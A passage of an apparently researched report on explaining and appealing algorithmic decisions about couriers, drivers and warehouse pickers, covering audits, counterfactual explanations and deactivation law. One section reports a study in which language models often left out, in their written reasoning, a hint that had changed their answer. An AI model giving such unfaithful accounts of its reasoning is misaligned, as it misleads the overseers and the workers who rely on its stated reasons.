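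Other results from the same test fit the conclusion less well. The model trained on 2019 data scored 0.83 on 2024 data, which should not have been possible if dynamic pricing had made the old patterns useless. The scores may also reflect something else, such as changes in Uber's records. The loss of a simple formula based on time and distance is better evidence that drivers can no longer work out their pay in advance.

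The 258 drivers are a tiny part of the roughly 100,000 who drive for Uber in the UK, and those who signed up with a campaign group may have been unhappier than most. Passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers also changed during the study, so the audit cannot show that dynamic pricing caused the fall in hourly pay. Uber did keep more than half the fare on some trips, but it is uncertain how common such trips are because the sample may be unrepresentative.

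The audit is also relevant to Uber's denial that it personalises pay. In a call with investors in February 2024, Uber's chief executive described "targeting of different trips to different drivers" based on their preferences and behaviour. Uber could do this without changing what each trip pays, so the statement does not necessarily contradict the denial. But a driver offered worse trips could still lose income, and an explanation limited to the price of each trip would leave out the reason.

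### What workers and customers believe

Workers who lack a reliable explanation have to work out the process for themselves. In *The Algorithmic-Human Manager*, the Indian workers who thought people decided their orders and pay pointed to a supervisor, a team leader or a store manager, among others. One worker suggested that companies start using AI to send couriers orders along their route. A worker who blames the store manager for a lost order may spend time complaining to someone who had no part in it.

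The researchers did not inspect any of the software, so they could not check these beliefs directly. Their view that algorithms made the decisions came from other research and interviews with 21 executives, business leaders and worker advocates. One practice described in those interviews was slowing down orders as workers approached a bonus target. This could be tested with pooled data by comparing the waiting times of couriers just below the target with those of nearby couriers who had no target. Without that comparison, a courier could mistake the end of the dinner rush for a deliberate slowdown.

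Some Uber drivers in the Oxford study suspected that refusing trips led to fewer offers. Drivers whose hourly pay held up after dynamic pricing tended to accept slightly more trips, but this is weak evidence of a penalty for refusing, since accepting more trips also reduces waiting time.

Customers' misreadings of the delivery map can also distort the data. One courier interviewed by Meng and colleagues avoided shortcuts because losing phone signal there would make the courier disappear from the customer's map. Location records therefore partly reflect couriers' attempts to avoid blame, and an auditor who reads a slow route as poor work would make the same mistake as the customers. Foodinho's system listed "Courier not moving" as a possible reason for blocking or closing an account. The company told the Garante that it did not use this reason in Italy and removed it in February 2024.

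### Five kinds of mismatch

An explanation can be accurate but leave out a factor. In December 2022, Foodinho told the Garante that its program assigned orders using the rider's vehicle and position, the distances to the restaurant and customer, and the phone's battery level. The list it gave in July 2023 also included other orders from the same restaurant and the cash the rider was carrying. The program may have changed in between, or the first list may have been incomplete. If the first list was incomplete, a rider who lost orders because of the cash they carried could not have learned the reason from it.

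An explanation can also name the wrong factor. Foodinho required riders to confirm their identity with a selfie, but a fault sometimes closed the app during the check. The system then recorded a failed attempt, which could lead to a wrongful block. In the Indian study, a worker who had sent a selfie in the company T-shirt received a penalty for not wearing it. Comparing the explanation with the company's records may not reveal the error, because the records can contain it too.

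The table adds the other three mismatches and the evidence most likely to reveal each.

| Mismatch | What is wrong with the explanation | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted factor | The reasons are true but incomplete | Outcomes that the stated rule cannot account for |
| Wrong factor | The stated reason did not apply to this worker | Evidence from outside the company's records, such as a screenshot |
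| Stock phrase | Workers in different situations receive the same text | Messages collected from many workers |
| Misleading average | A correct overall figure hides large differences between cases | Pooled access requests |
| Claimed human decision | Software decided, or a person approved the result without a real review | Records of what reviewers looked at and how often they changed the outcome |

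No one knows how common these mismatches are. The best evidence comes from two companies that had already attracted complaints, so it cannot show what share of all explanations is misleading. More evidence is hard to gather. The European Centre for Social Welfare Policy and Research showed that workers' data could help check whether platforms were following collective agreements, but found that workers in Austria, France and Spain had trouble exercising their data rights.

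### Freight and warehouses

There appear to be few outside audits of freight and warehouse software. The work platform audits that Binns and colleagues discuss all concern gig work, including ride-hailing and Shipt, a US shopping and delivery service. The closest equivalents for warehouses are official investigations, such as the French inspection of Amazon's scanner data and California's case over undeclared quotas. These investigations examined whether the tracking and the notices were lawful, not whether the reasons given to individual pickers matched the decisions.

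The methods that worked for apps are harder to use here. A courier can install the app on a spare phone, but the picker's scanner belongs to the warehouse, and the picker could be fired for tampering with it. A haulage company with 50 drivers could not supply 258 sets of records. Combining data from several companies would mix different programs and settings.

Comparing outcomes with the stated rule is more practical. Suppose a group of drivers lists 40 loads that a dispatcher refused them for lack of hours. If their logs show enough time for 12 of them, those 12 explanations need checking. The dispatch program might have predicted heavy traffic or saved a driver's hours for a longer trip the next day, and only its records would show which.

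Pickers could run a similar test if their warehouse claims to warn only those who work at less than 90 per cent of the median rate. Some states entitle them to request the speed data they would need. If the median is 110 items an hour, the threshold is 99. A picker who received a warning at 104 would have good reason to ask what other factors the warehouse had used.

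## How an optimised decision can be explained faithfully

When a courier asks why an order went to someone else, the platform can most easily list the courier's own details, such as distance, vehicle and punctuality, with the weight of each in the score. This list can misdescribe the decision even if every item is correct, because the program evaluates all the couriers and orders together.

In the earlier example with three couriers and three orders, courier A was nearest to order 1, at 4 minutes, but B got it. The best assignment needed 18 minutes of travel in total, and the best one with A on order 1 needed 26. Even if A had been at the restaurant door, the second total would have been 22 minutes, still more than 18. A list of factors that gave distance the greatest weight would wrongly suggest that moving closer might have helped A.

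Three single changes would have given A the order, and all of them concern order 2:

| Travel time to order 2 | In the example | For A to get order 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Courier A | 5 minutes | More than 13 minutes |
| Courier B | 15 minutes | Less than 7 minutes |
| Courier C | 14 minutes | Less than 3 minutes |

Making B slower to reach order 1 would not have helped A, because C would then have taken the order, for a total of 25 minutes.

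Afifi (2026), in *Constraint-Anchored Attribution*, found a similar weakness in explanations of neural networks that plan routes. The usual methods measure how strongly the network's choice responds to each input. Afifi's method also measures how tightly each constraint, such as a delivery window or a truck's capacity, limits the best solution. To compare them, Afifi altered the inputs until the network chose a different stop and noted which kind of input had changed most. On delivery routes with time windows, the usual method named the same kind in 75 per cent of cases and Afifi's in 97 per cent. On routes planned to earn as much as possible within a travel limit, the figures were 35 and 77 per cent. Guessing among the three kinds of input would score about as well as the usual method did there. These figures measure agreement with a single test of Afifi's own, so they may overstate how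 often the newer method finds the true reason.

### The smallest change that would have altered the result

A counterfactual explanation avoids listing weights. *Counterfactual Explanations for Optimization-Based Decisions in the Context of the GDPR* (Korikov, Shleyfman and Beck, 2021) shows how to calculate one for an optimisation program. In its main example, a patient asks why an appointment can't be next month. The method finds the smallest change in the patient's own priority level that would make an earlier date part of the best schedule.

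For programs that select people to maximise a total score, the calculation is short:

$$\text{score needed} = \text{current score} + (\text{best total} - \text{best total with this person selected})$$

Suppose a warehouse fills two places on a shift from three pickers who score 90, 84 and 80. One of the two must have a forklift licence, and only the picker who scored 80 has one. The best permitted pair is therefore 90 and 80, which totals 170. The best pair that includes the picker with 84 totals 164, so that picker was 6 points short and needed 90 to tie. "You scored 84 and needed more than 90" is true, but the picker will also want to know about the licence, because a colleague with a lower score got the shift.

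The method fails for courier A. Dispatch minimises travel time, so the formula subtracts the difference and gives 4 − (26 − 18) = −4 minutes, which is impossible. Korikov and colleagues allow a change only to the figure attached to the result in question, so the method leaves out A's distance to order 2. They also exclude changes to other people's figures, partly for privacy and partly because they think the questioner learns little from them. Excluding them is reasonable when the questioner is a patient, but in dispatch the other couriers' positions are often the reason for the decision.

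They also leave out ties, because an explanation that cites "arbitrary details of the algorithm" would satisfy nobody. But for the tied assignments at DoorDash, that would be the only faithful explanation.

Some decisions depend on a rule instead of a score. Gupta, Genç and O'Sullivan (2022), in *Finding Counterfactual Explanations through Constraint Relaxations*, give the example of a lecturer who wants to teach on Monday instead of Friday, which would require another course to move to Tuesday. Their method first loosens everyone's requirements as far as possible, then tightens them one at a time until they conflict. A roster program could use it to tell a picker that Thursday off would have been possible with a minimum crew of five instead of six. The picker cannot change the minimum, but a union could ask for a lower one. The order in which the method tightens the requirements may determine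 which one appears to be the obstacle.

When several changes would each alter the decision, which one is smallest depends on the unit. In the table, changing either A's or B's time to order 2 by just over 8 minutes would be enough. As a percentage, B's change is much smaller, at about 53 per cent against 160 for A's. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) points out that features rarely share a meaningful scale. A courier's score might combine minutes, ratings and cancelled shifts, and a company could choose units that always make a change in the worker's own conduct look smallest.

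### Explanations that promise a different result

Kurtz, Birbil and den Hertog (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Linear Optimization*, distinguish three versions of a counterfactual. Applied to courier A, they are:

- **Weak:** at least one of the best solutions gives A the order. This is true if A is exactly 13 minutes from order 2, because two assignments then tie at 26 minutes, but the program may choose the other one.
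- **Strong:** every best solution gives A the order. For this, A has to be more than 13 minutes from order 2.
- **Relative:** some solution gives A the order without exceeding a stated cost. If the company accepted a total 25 per cent above the best, or 22.5 minutes, A would have had to be half a minute from order 1.

Only a strong counterfactual guarantees a different result. In one test, a food supplier wanted to know what prices would get her beans and rice into a low-cost food basket. The weak counterfactual cut her price for beans from 1,434 to 150 and for rice from 1,336 to 75, but the program still bought only a rival's wheat. A courier could likewise do what a weak counterfactual describes and gain nothing.

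Strong counterfactuals are also the hardest to calculate. In a larger version of the food problem, relative ones took a fraction of a second and weak ones up to about a minute when only prices could change. The researchers often could not confirm that the strong ones were correct.

A relative counterfactual does not explain the program's decision, because the program would still reject the alternative. It is more useful for bargaining over how much extra cost the company should accept. Kurtz and colleagues suggest using counterfactuals in negotiations, and recall that staff at Netherlands Railways objected to early versions of the 2006 timetable because every working day was much the same. The staff accepted the schedules after the company added variety and explained the result better, though the variety may have mattered more than the explanation.

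### How much computing an explanation needs

A driver either gets a load or does not, so dispatch usually needs an integer program, which works in whole units. *Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems* (Engelhardt, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding a counterfactual, the smallest change that would lead to a different decision, can be harder than solving the program itself, even if only one constraint may change. The researchers ran 960 tests on problems with 10 to 40 items, in which figures could change by up to 5 per cent. Their methods found the smallest change in 668 cases and showed that no permitted change would work in 250. The other 42 were unresolved after ten hours.

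A citywide dispatch problem is far larger. In *Decision-Tree Surrogates for Weak Counterfactual Explanations in Integer Optimization*, Goerigk, Kurtz and Merten (2026) think exact answers cannot yet be computed for problems of realistic size. They offer a faster approximate method and tested it on choosing items for a limited space and on deciding where to open facilities.

These difficulties arise mainly when many figures can change together, but a worker's question is usually narrower. To find out how much more time a truck driver needed to get a load, a company could rerun the program with the driver's remaining time raised by 15 minutes, then by 30, and so on until the driver gets the load. Checking a proposed counterfactual is much easier than finding one, since the company only has to enter the changed figure and see who gets the load. An approximate method may overstate the change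 the driver needed, but a rerun can confirm that the change would have worked.

The rerun has to use the program that made the decision. Meituan's program does not guarantee the best assignment, so a counterfactual calculated for the best assignment could be false for the assignment the courier received. The company also has to keep the positions, predictions and weights from the time of the decision, because all of them will have changed by the time the courier asks.

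### Showing what the alternative would have cost

Courier A might learn more from a contrastive explanation, which compares the decision with the one the worker wanted. Giving A order 1 would have saved A one minute of travel, but B would have had to take order 2 and travel nine minutes longer, so total travel time would have risen by eight minutes.

Zehtabi, Pozanco and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Explanations of Centralized Multi-agent Optimization Solutions*, automated this comparison. Their method forces the program to grant the worker's request, solves the problem again and lists the differences. It can favour solutions close to the original, which keeps the list short. They tried it on four kinds of problem, including sharing tasks among workers and planning vehicle routes. Explaining a route took less time than planning it, but explaining a division of tasks took longer than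 making it, though usually no more than about ten times as long.

The comparison shows how much worse the alternative would be, but a worker may also want to know which rules make it worse. *Exploiting Constraint Reasoning to Build Graphical Explanations for Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2025) links the relevant constraints in a "graph of reasons". For project schedules, building the graph was much faster than solving another optimisation problem. For auctions, it took less than a minute on small and medium cases, but large ones were harder.

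RouteExplainer, a system by Kikuta and colleagues, compares alternatives in the same way to explain the order of stops on a route. If a driver asks why the routing program chose a distant customer before a nearby one, RouteExplainer keeps the route up to that point, makes the nearby customer the next stop and replans the rest. The driver might then learn that the nearby stop would have saved ten minutes at first but made the truck miss the distant customer's delivery window.

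RouteExplainer also labels the purpose of each leg, such as saving distance or meeting a delivery window. To create the training labels, the researchers solved the problem again without the time windows. If the next stop stayed the same, they labelled the leg as saving distance. The trained classifier scored between 84 and 95 out of 100 on three kinds of routing problem, but only 67 to 79 on a fourth with three possible purposes. It labelled 10,000 routes in three seconds or less, which would help a company that receives many questions, but it could still give a driver the wrong purpose for a leg.

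RouteExplainer explains the order of stops by changing the next stop, and it leaves the demand and delivery windows alone. Afifi objects that about 81 per cent of RouteExplainer's alternatives are impossible, with negative demand or delivery windows that close before they open. The objection seems misplaced, because that figure comes from random changes that Afifi made to the inputs without checking them. A more serious limitation for drivers is that RouteExplainer does not explain why the program gave them the load.

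### What to disclose about other workers

A full comparison would tell A that B was 6 minutes from one restaurant and 15 from another, which is B's personal data. The company could give only the total: "Giving you this order would have added eight minutes to the three deliveries." But A knows that order 1 was one minute closer than order 2, and can infer that the other couriers would have needed nine minutes more. In a small town with three couriers, someone who collected enough of these answers might work out where a colleague usually waits.

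Rounding times to the nearest five minutes and leaving out names would reduce the risk. In research that Zehtabi and colleagues cite, people preferred explanations that used only information everyone already had. In a serious dispute, a court or regulator could examine the full comparison, as the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling allows.

The risk that workers will use an explanation to manipulate the system depends on how long the information stays useful. Courier A might learn that being further from order 2 would have helped, but within a minute both orders have gone and the couriers have moved. A fixed threshold stays useful for longer, but if it is for punctual deliveries, the company wants workers to aim for it. The risk is greater when workers can improve a number, such as a scan count, without working better. Amazon workers found ways to do this on their own, so keeping a poor measure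 secret offers limited protection.

### Choosing a rule that can be stated in full

A company can avoid much of this difficulty by using a simpler rule, such as taking orders in sequence and giving each one to the nearest free courier. A would get order 1, C order 2 and B order 3. The platform could explain any result in one sentence, but total travel would rise from 18 minutes to 29. If order 2 had come first, the same rule would have produced the best assignment. Because the loss depends on the sequence of orders, a company would have to measure it on its own orders, and couriers paid per delivery would bear part of it.

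Goerigk and colleagues also note that simpler methods can produce worse solutions. Some people may accept the loss in quality. According to psychological research summarised in *Unpacking Interpretability* (2026), people tend to favour solutions they can follow or justify, even over better ones they cannot.

Simple rules are easier to use for schedules than for live dispatch. Kurtz and colleagues describe preparing a small set of solutions in advance and using a decision tree to choose among them. A warehouse could publish four standard rosters and the forecast order volume that triggers each one. A picker who lost a Thursday shift could then check the forecast and the roster. The picker would still need evidence that the warehouse made the forecast honestly, but would not have to understand an optimisation program.

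### Reasons written by a language model

A language model can explain a calculation in readable prose, but it can also write an equally readable reason that is not based on any calculation. In *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (2026), other software first extracts the constraints behind a recommended university degree plan, and the language model only puts them into words. The researchers chose this design because language models are prone to giving incorrect and uninformative explanations when they find the reasons themselves. RouteExplainer likewise gave GPT-4 a finished comparison of two routes. Its researchers judged the resulting text on one sightseeing route in Kyoto and did not test it on users.

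Suppose a dispatch log shows that a driver had 5 hours left and the load needed 5.5. A language model given those figures can write, "You were half an hour short." Other software can then check that every number and reason in the message appears in the log. If the model is given only the driver's profile and the fact that someone else got the load, it may mention a recent late delivery. The driver cannot tell from the wording which message came from the log, and in the second case neither can the company.

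When a language model makes the decision itself, its stated reasons can still be incomplete. In 2025 Anthropic, an AI company, added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined cases where a hint had changed a model's answer. Its Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. These models are now old, and answering exam questions differs from dispatching trucks. A haulage company could run a similar test on its own system by changing one fact, such as how often a driver refuses loads. If the decision changes but the stated reasons never mention refusals, those reasons are not faithful.

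### How people respond to explanations

Researchers have tested few of these methods on the people who would receive the explanations. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2021 review of 100 ways to produce counterfactuals, only a few of which had support from user studies.

Zehtabi and colleagues tested their comparisons on 207 computer science students. Each student saw results that were deliberately bad for them and then received one of three explanations. The first gave no reason and said only, "Sorry, this is what the algorithm generated." The second gave the overall cost of the alternative, and the third listed every difference. The table shows the average answers, on a scale from 1 to 5, for the problem of sharing tasks among workers.

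| | Satisfaction with the result | Wish to complain |
|---|---|---|
| Before any explanation | 1.79 | 3.82 |
| After the empty explanation | 1.63 | 4.00 |
| After the overall cost | 2.70 | 2.67 |
| After the full list | 2.59 | 2.89 |

The real explanations also worked better than the empty one in the other three problems. For vehicle routes and wedding seating, students were more satisfied with the full list than with the overall cost, but there was little difference in the two simpler problems.

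An apology obviously contains no reasons, so the experiment does not show whether a detailed but false explanation would have persuaded people as well as a true one. The students were also less inclined to complain even though their results had not improved. That saves time if the decision was correct, but if the program used a wrong arrival time, a convincing explanation could discourage the driver from reporting the error. The students had no such errors to find and no wages at stake.

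A second study compared these contrastive explanations with counterfactuals among 40 computer science students and graduates. When the task was choosing items for a shared store, the contrastive explanations reduced participants' wish to complain more than the counterfactuals did. For wedding seating, the two did not clearly differ. The researchers left out vehicle routes because the counterfactuals would have suggested changing the distances on the map, which is much the same problem as courier A's.

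People can also read too much into a counterfactual. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes a loan applicant who learns what income and account balance would have been enough for approval, and assumes that the advice will still hold two years later and that earning even more can only help. Neither is certain with a complex model. A courier who learns that 94 per cent punctuality would have secured an early booking slot might likewise assume that it will be enough next month, when everyone else's scores may have risen. The explanation should at least give the week it applies to.

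Evidence from workers is weaker. *When Algorithms Manage Humans* links poor performance to systems that are hard to understand, but its survey of 464 people mainly measured how closely the software constrained and monitored them, so it cannot distinguish clear systems from unclear ones. Workers also answered the survey only once, which makes cause and effect hard to establish.

A platform could better test whether faithful explanations help couriers spot mistakes by randomly assigning couriers to receive a faithful explanation, an empty one or none, then checking every decision for errors. If faithful explanations help, couriers who receive them should complain more about wrong decisions and less about correct ones than the other couriers do.

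## Individual appeals, human review and the right to refuse

A courier who receives an accurate explanation of why the platform closed their account still has to get the account reopened. How well an appeal works depends on whether the company reverses a wrong decision, how long that takes, whether the worker recovers the lost pay, and whether the company changes the rule that caused the mistake.

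The share of appeals that succeed can be misleading. Suppose a platform closes 100 accounts by mistake, 40 of those couriers appeal, and 20 win. Half the appeals succeeded, but 80 couriers are still wrongly locked out.

### Appeals to the company

Workers usually appeal first to the company that made the decision. In the Texas survey mentioned earlier, which Human Rights Watch conducted in 2023, 40 of the 127 workers had lost an account to deactivation. Nearly half of those 40, at most 19 people, were later cleared of wrongdoing (Human Rights Watch, 2025). The organisation takes this as a sign that many deactivations are mistakes.

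The sample was not random and probably missed people who had lost their accounts for good and moved to other work, which would make successful appeals look more common than they are. The figure does not show how long workers waited to get back on the app, or whether anyone compensated them for lost earnings.

Companies rarely disclose the outcomes of workers' appeals, but one courier's record emerged in an Australian case, the Fair Work Commission's *Gopal Bandameeda v Amazon Commercial Services Pty Ltd* (2025). Amazon Flex, the company's delivery app, had sent Bandameeda at least a dozen "defect notices" in about two years, mostly about packages that customers had not received or that he had not delivered. He replied to 11, and Amazon accepted six of the replies. None of those notices had led to the loss of his account. When he did lose it, his appeal was much less successful.

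### When human review is only nominal

A reviewer who can only confirm the software's decision or pass the case to another team has no authority to correct a mistake. Lack of time can also prevent corrections. A reviewer with 160 cases in an eight-hour day has three minutes for each, which is not enough to phone a customer and wait for an answer.

Even a reviewer with authority and time may see only the same faulty data the software used. In the earlier example of the closed account, a reviewer would repeat the error unless they checked the faulty map against new evidence, such as the courier's photograph of the door.

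A low reversal rate does not prove that reviews are a formality, because the software may usually be right. A company could test its reviewers by adding 100 past decisions that it knows were mistakes to their regular cases. If the reviewers approve 90 of those decisions, they are catching one mistake in ten. Courts have instead had to infer the quality of a review from the records, as the Amsterdam appeal court did with Uber.

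### Appeals outside the company in the United States

Washington State, Seattle and Australia have each created a way for workers to challenge deactivation. The schemes differ in what a worker can challenge and who examines the case.

| | Washington State | Seattle | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers covered | Ride-hailing drivers | App-based workers such as couriers | Drivers and couriers with six months of regular platform work |
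| What they can challenge | Loss of access for three or more days in a row | A permanent or temporary block | Loss of access, or a change that in effect ends the work |
| Who examines the case | The company, under a process agreed with a drivers' centre | The company, while the city enforces the procedure | A national employment tribunal |

Under a 2022 law, Washington State hired the Drivers Union, a non-profit, to run a resource centre that represents drivers in their appeals. Insurance Journal's *Washington Selects Operator for Rideshare Driver Resource Center* (2022) puts the first contract at $5.4 million over two years for an estimated 85,000 drivers, which works out at about $32 per driver a year. The Washington Administrative Code's *Deactivations* requires each ride-hailing company to agree an appeals process with the centre, subject to state approval.

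Uber's agreement does not let drivers appeal some of the most serious cases, including deactivations for sexual harassment or assault, according to the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Uber drivers in Washington state gain appeal rights under first-in-nation agreement*. Drivers also cannot appeal suspensions shorter than three days, however often they happen. A driver whom the software blocked every Friday and Saturday would lose the busiest nights of the week without being able to appeal.

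In a 2021 report on an earlier Seattle centre, the Drivers Union argued that rights have little effect unless someone helps drivers use them, especially drivers who speak limited English. The union runs the centre and so has an interest in that conclusion, but the Australian case supports it. It is hard to find figures on how many Washington drivers have won back their accounts, how quickly, and with how much back pay.

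Seattle's ordinance, in effect since January 2025, requires a company to publish its reasons for deactivating workers, give notice in most cases, and provide the records behind the decision. The reasons must relate to running the service safely and efficiently. But until 31 May 2027 the city can enforce only certain procedural requirements, according to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance*. The city can therefore investigate a company that sends a courier no records, but a courier who receives records that plainly do not justify the deactivation may have to wait until the city's wider powers take effect.

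Uber and Instacart, a grocery delivery company, argued that the ordinance violates their freedom of speech. In *Uber Technologies, Inc. v. City of Seattle* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to block it. The court did not decide whether any worker had lost an account unfairly. *Seattle Fights Uber, Instacart Bid To Undo 9th Circ. Gig Ruling* (Morse, 2026) reports that the companies then asked the court to reconsider and that the city opposed the request in June.

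Uber agreed in 2016 to let the Independent Drivers Guild, a drivers' group that it helps to fund, represent New York City drivers in appeals, but drivers there were still reporting poor results nine years later. *New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft's 'Unfair' Driver Deactivation Practices* (Khafagy, 2025) describes an analysis of nearly 350 surveys from drivers whom Uber or Lyft had deactivated. Most had received no notice and had not overturned the decision. The New York Taxi Workers Alliance, a rival drivers' organisation, collected the surveys, and drivers who had already won their appeals had less reason to contact it. This bias is the opposite of the one in Texas, so the true success rate could lie between the two results.

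### Australia's unfair deactivation claims

Since 26 February 2025, Australian platform workers have been able to challenge a deactivation at the Fair Work Commission, the national employment tribunal. They must normally apply within 21 days and must have earned less than a set limit. Owner-drivers in road transport can make a similar claim if a company unfairly ends their contract.

Under a government code, a platform must tell the worker why it is considering deactivation, allow a reasonable time to reply, and arrange a conversation if the worker asks for one. A person must then consider the reply and make any further inquiries it reasonably calls for. If the platform complies with the code, the worker's claim fails. A platform that does not comply can still win by proving serious misconduct, but a reasonable belief that the worker did something wrong is not enough.

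The Commission can order the platform to restore the account and repay lost earnings. It cannot award compensation in place of the account, so a worker who no longer wants to use the app has little to gain from a claim. Lost pay is

$$\text{average weekly earnings} \times \text{weeks lost} - \text{replacement earnings} - \text{expenses saved}.$$

For example, a courier who averaged A$800 a week and lost 36 weeks of work on the platform would start with A$28,800 in lost earnings. If the courier earned A$12,000 from replacement work and saved A$5,000 on fuel and other costs, the platform would owe A$11,800.

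The formula does not count the extra hours a worker may need to earn the same amount elsewhere. In a 2026 case summarised in FairWorkMate's *Application by the Applicant* (2026), a driver worked for DiDi, DoorDash and another company after Uber deactivated him. He argued that he had worked longer hours at a lower hourly rate, but the Commission found that he had lost no pay and did not order any.

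### The envelope on the table

Bandameeda's case shows how an outside tribunal can correct a review that the company barely carried out. On 4 April 2025 he had to deliver an envelope slightly too big for the customer's mailbox. The front door was open, and he called out twice. By his account, which the Commission accepted, a man in the house told him to drop it inside. He took a few steps in, left the envelope on a table and photographed it. The customer, who was out, saw the photograph and complained that a courier had entered the house.

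Amazon suspended Bandameeda at 11:46 on 7 April and gave him 48 hours to respond. He replied within two hours. He found it hard to explain himself in written English, so he included the phone numbers of his wife and a friend, but Amazon called neither. The final notice arrived at 8:56 the next morning, when more than half of the 48 hours remained.

Amazon's main reason was accurate. The courier had entered the house, which Amazon prohibited in one line of a ten-page document linked from its terms of service. But other rules told couriers not to leave packages where someone could take them or the weather could damage them. The day was windy, and the doorstep was visible from the street. Commissioner Allison found that he had made a reasonable choice between conflicting rules, and that Amazon would probably have realised this if it had given him a proper chance to respond.

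In the final notice, Amazon also claimed that it had warned Bandameeda before. The commissioner found that the earlier defect notices were mostly automated and did not amount to warnings. Bandameeda had completed about 22,000 deliveries, and the app rated him "Fantastic", its highest standing. Amazon's witness had not taken part in the review and could not show that anyone had considered Bandameeda's reply.

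On 16 December 2025, 251 days after the deactivation, the Commission ordered Amazon to restore the courier's account within a week. It also decided that he should recover his lost earnings and told the two sides to try to agree on the amount. The order covered only his account. The commissioner suggested, but did not order, that Amazon make clear which rule takes priority and train couriers to refuse when customers invite them in.

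### What other Australian claims have achieved

Uber deactivated Mohammad Hotak's account on 8 April 2025 after a dispute with passengers, and reactivated it 41 days later, shortly before the company had to answer his claim. Uber then argued that the Fair Work Commission could no longer order a remedy. In *Mohammad Shareef Hotak v Rasier Pacific Pty Ltd* (2025), three members of the Commission rejected that argument and ordered Uber to restore his lost pay. The decision also helps other workers, because a platform can no longer avoid paying for lost weeks by reopening an account just before a hearing.

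The lawyers Motro and Setter note that the Commission could not remove negative reviews. If a platform uses reviews to rank drivers, a reinstated driver could return to work with a lower rank because of the same disputed incident.

Uber Eats reopened a courier's account 52 days after he applied, and the Fair Work Commission still ordered the company to compensate him for lost pay. Workers who had to wait for a ruling lost more time. In October 2025 the Commission ordered Uber to reactivate a driver it had removed in June, and in January 2026 the Commission ordered Uber Eats to reactivate a courier it had removed the previous July.

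Other workers lost, including two whose cases FairWorkMate describes. Uber deactivated a driver with more than 16,000 trips after reports of substance abuse, and the Commission found that the deactivation was not unfair. An Amazon courier's claim failed because she had not worked regularly for six months. Workers who lose also have limited prospects in court, where judges generally look for legal errors instead of deciding the facts again. Australasian Lawyer's *Federal Court dismisses Uber driver’s challenge to deactivation* (2026) reports that the court dismissed one driver's challenge because his AI-assisted arguments identified no such error.

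Published rulings don't show how often claims succeed, because many claims probably settle. For ordinary unfair dismissal cases, the Fair Work Commission's *Report to the Fair Work Ombudsman Oct-Dec 2025* records 4,841 applications by employees and 4,030 cases that ended without a ruling. It does not list deactivations separately. Of the 33 dismissals that the Commission found unfair that quarter, six led to reinstatement and 24 to compensation. Deactivated workers who win are therefore more likely to get their work back than dismissed employees who win, partly because the law does not offer deactivated workers compensation instead.

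Uber objects that such claims can put passengers at risk. *Uber claims gig worker laws are jeopardising passenger safety* (So, 2026) reports that the company raised its concerns with Victoria's transport safety regulator after a Commission decision. The objection has some merit. A passenger may report a real assault and then decline to give evidence, so a ruling that the company did not prove misconduct doesn't establish that none occurred. But if an unexamined complaint were enough to remove a driver, drivers could lose their income over false complaints.

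Australian law partly addresses this by letting a platform suspend a worker for up to seven business days if it reasonably believes safety requires the suspension. That gives the platform time to speak to both sides, though a complicated case may take longer. Washington's exclusions protect passengers more simply but leave a wrongly accused driver without an outside appeal.

### Refusing an unsafe load

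A truck driver may need protection before the company has made any decision the driver could appeal. US law prohibits truck drivers from driving when they are too tired or ill to do so safely, and companies may not require or allow it. This applies even when the log shows hours remaining, so a driver with four hours left who can hardly stay awake must stop.

The federal ban on coercing drivers, in force since 2016, covers threats to withhold work from a driver who has said that a trip would break safety rules. The driver therefore has to state the objection, preferably in writing, and has 90 days to complain to FMCSA. The agency can fine the company, but the fine does not repay the driver or restore a lost job.

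The Surface Transportation Assistance Act prohibits retaliation against drivers who report safety problems or refuse to drive unsafely. A driver has 180 days to complain to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency. OSHA can order reinstatement, back pay and damages. The driver has to show that the refusal contributed to the punishment. The employer can then defend itself with clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the refusal.

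A refusal is easiest to defend when anyone can check from the planned times that the trip would break the legal limit. In the loading example in the section on driving limits, the trip would have ended an hour after the legal window closed because of the four hours at the dock. The law can also protect a driver who refuses because of a bad night's sleep, but that driver needs other evidence, such as a message sent to the dispatcher at the time.

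OSHA receives a few hundred complaints under the Act each year. It upholds only a small share, and more are settled or dismissed. These totals combine refusals over hours with disputes about brakes, loads and other hazards, so they do not show how safe it is to refuse an illegal run. They also leave out drivers who gave in or never complained. Figures on how often coercion complaints lead to a fine are even harder to find.

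Alphonse Maddin, a driver for TransAm Trucking, won reinstatement, but it took years. One night in January 2009, his trailer's brakes froze on an Illinois roadside, and the heater in his cab was not working. The company told him to wait for a repair truck. With his body going numb, he unhitched the trailer and drove off to get warm, then came back when help arrived. TransAm fired him for abandoning the load. OSHA dismissed his complaint, but a Labor Department judge ordered reinstatement with back pay, and a federal appeals court upheld the result in 2016. One appeals judge dissented, arguing that Maddin had not refused to operate the truck because he had driven it.

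Maddin got his dismissal reversed and recovered pay, but it took a very long time. His dismissal also had a date and a stated reason, whereas an owner-operator, a driver who owns the truck and takes loads from other companies, may just stop hearing from one of them. The Act covers independent contractors while they are driving, but it is easier to apply to a company that regularly hires the same owner-operator than to a broker who offers occasional loads.

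Suppose a broker's program offered an owner-operator 20 loads in the month before a refusal and 12 in the month after. If offers to similar trucks fell from 20 to 15, a weaker market could explain five of the eight missing loads. The other three might be due to retaliation or chance. The driver cannot see what other trucks were offered, and so cannot make even this comparison.

As with couriers, a program that uses past refusals to predict who will accept could send a driver fewer offers even if no one at the broker decided to punish them. Brokers could prevent this by recording the reason for each refusal and leaving safety refusals out of the prediction. Drivers might then label other refusals as safety concerns, so a broker would need to check some of these claims against logs and planned times.

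The EU's ban on dangerous pay incentives, described in the section on driving limits, is meant to reduce the pressure on drivers before they have to refuse a trip. Since 2020 it has expressly covered incentives linked to the speed of delivery, and it also protects drivers supplied by another company. A €50 bonus for arriving by 18:00 could be unlawful if a driver could earn it only by skipping a break. Inspectors can act against such a bonus before any driver refuses a trip, but the ban does not itself reinstate a driver who lost their job for refusing one.

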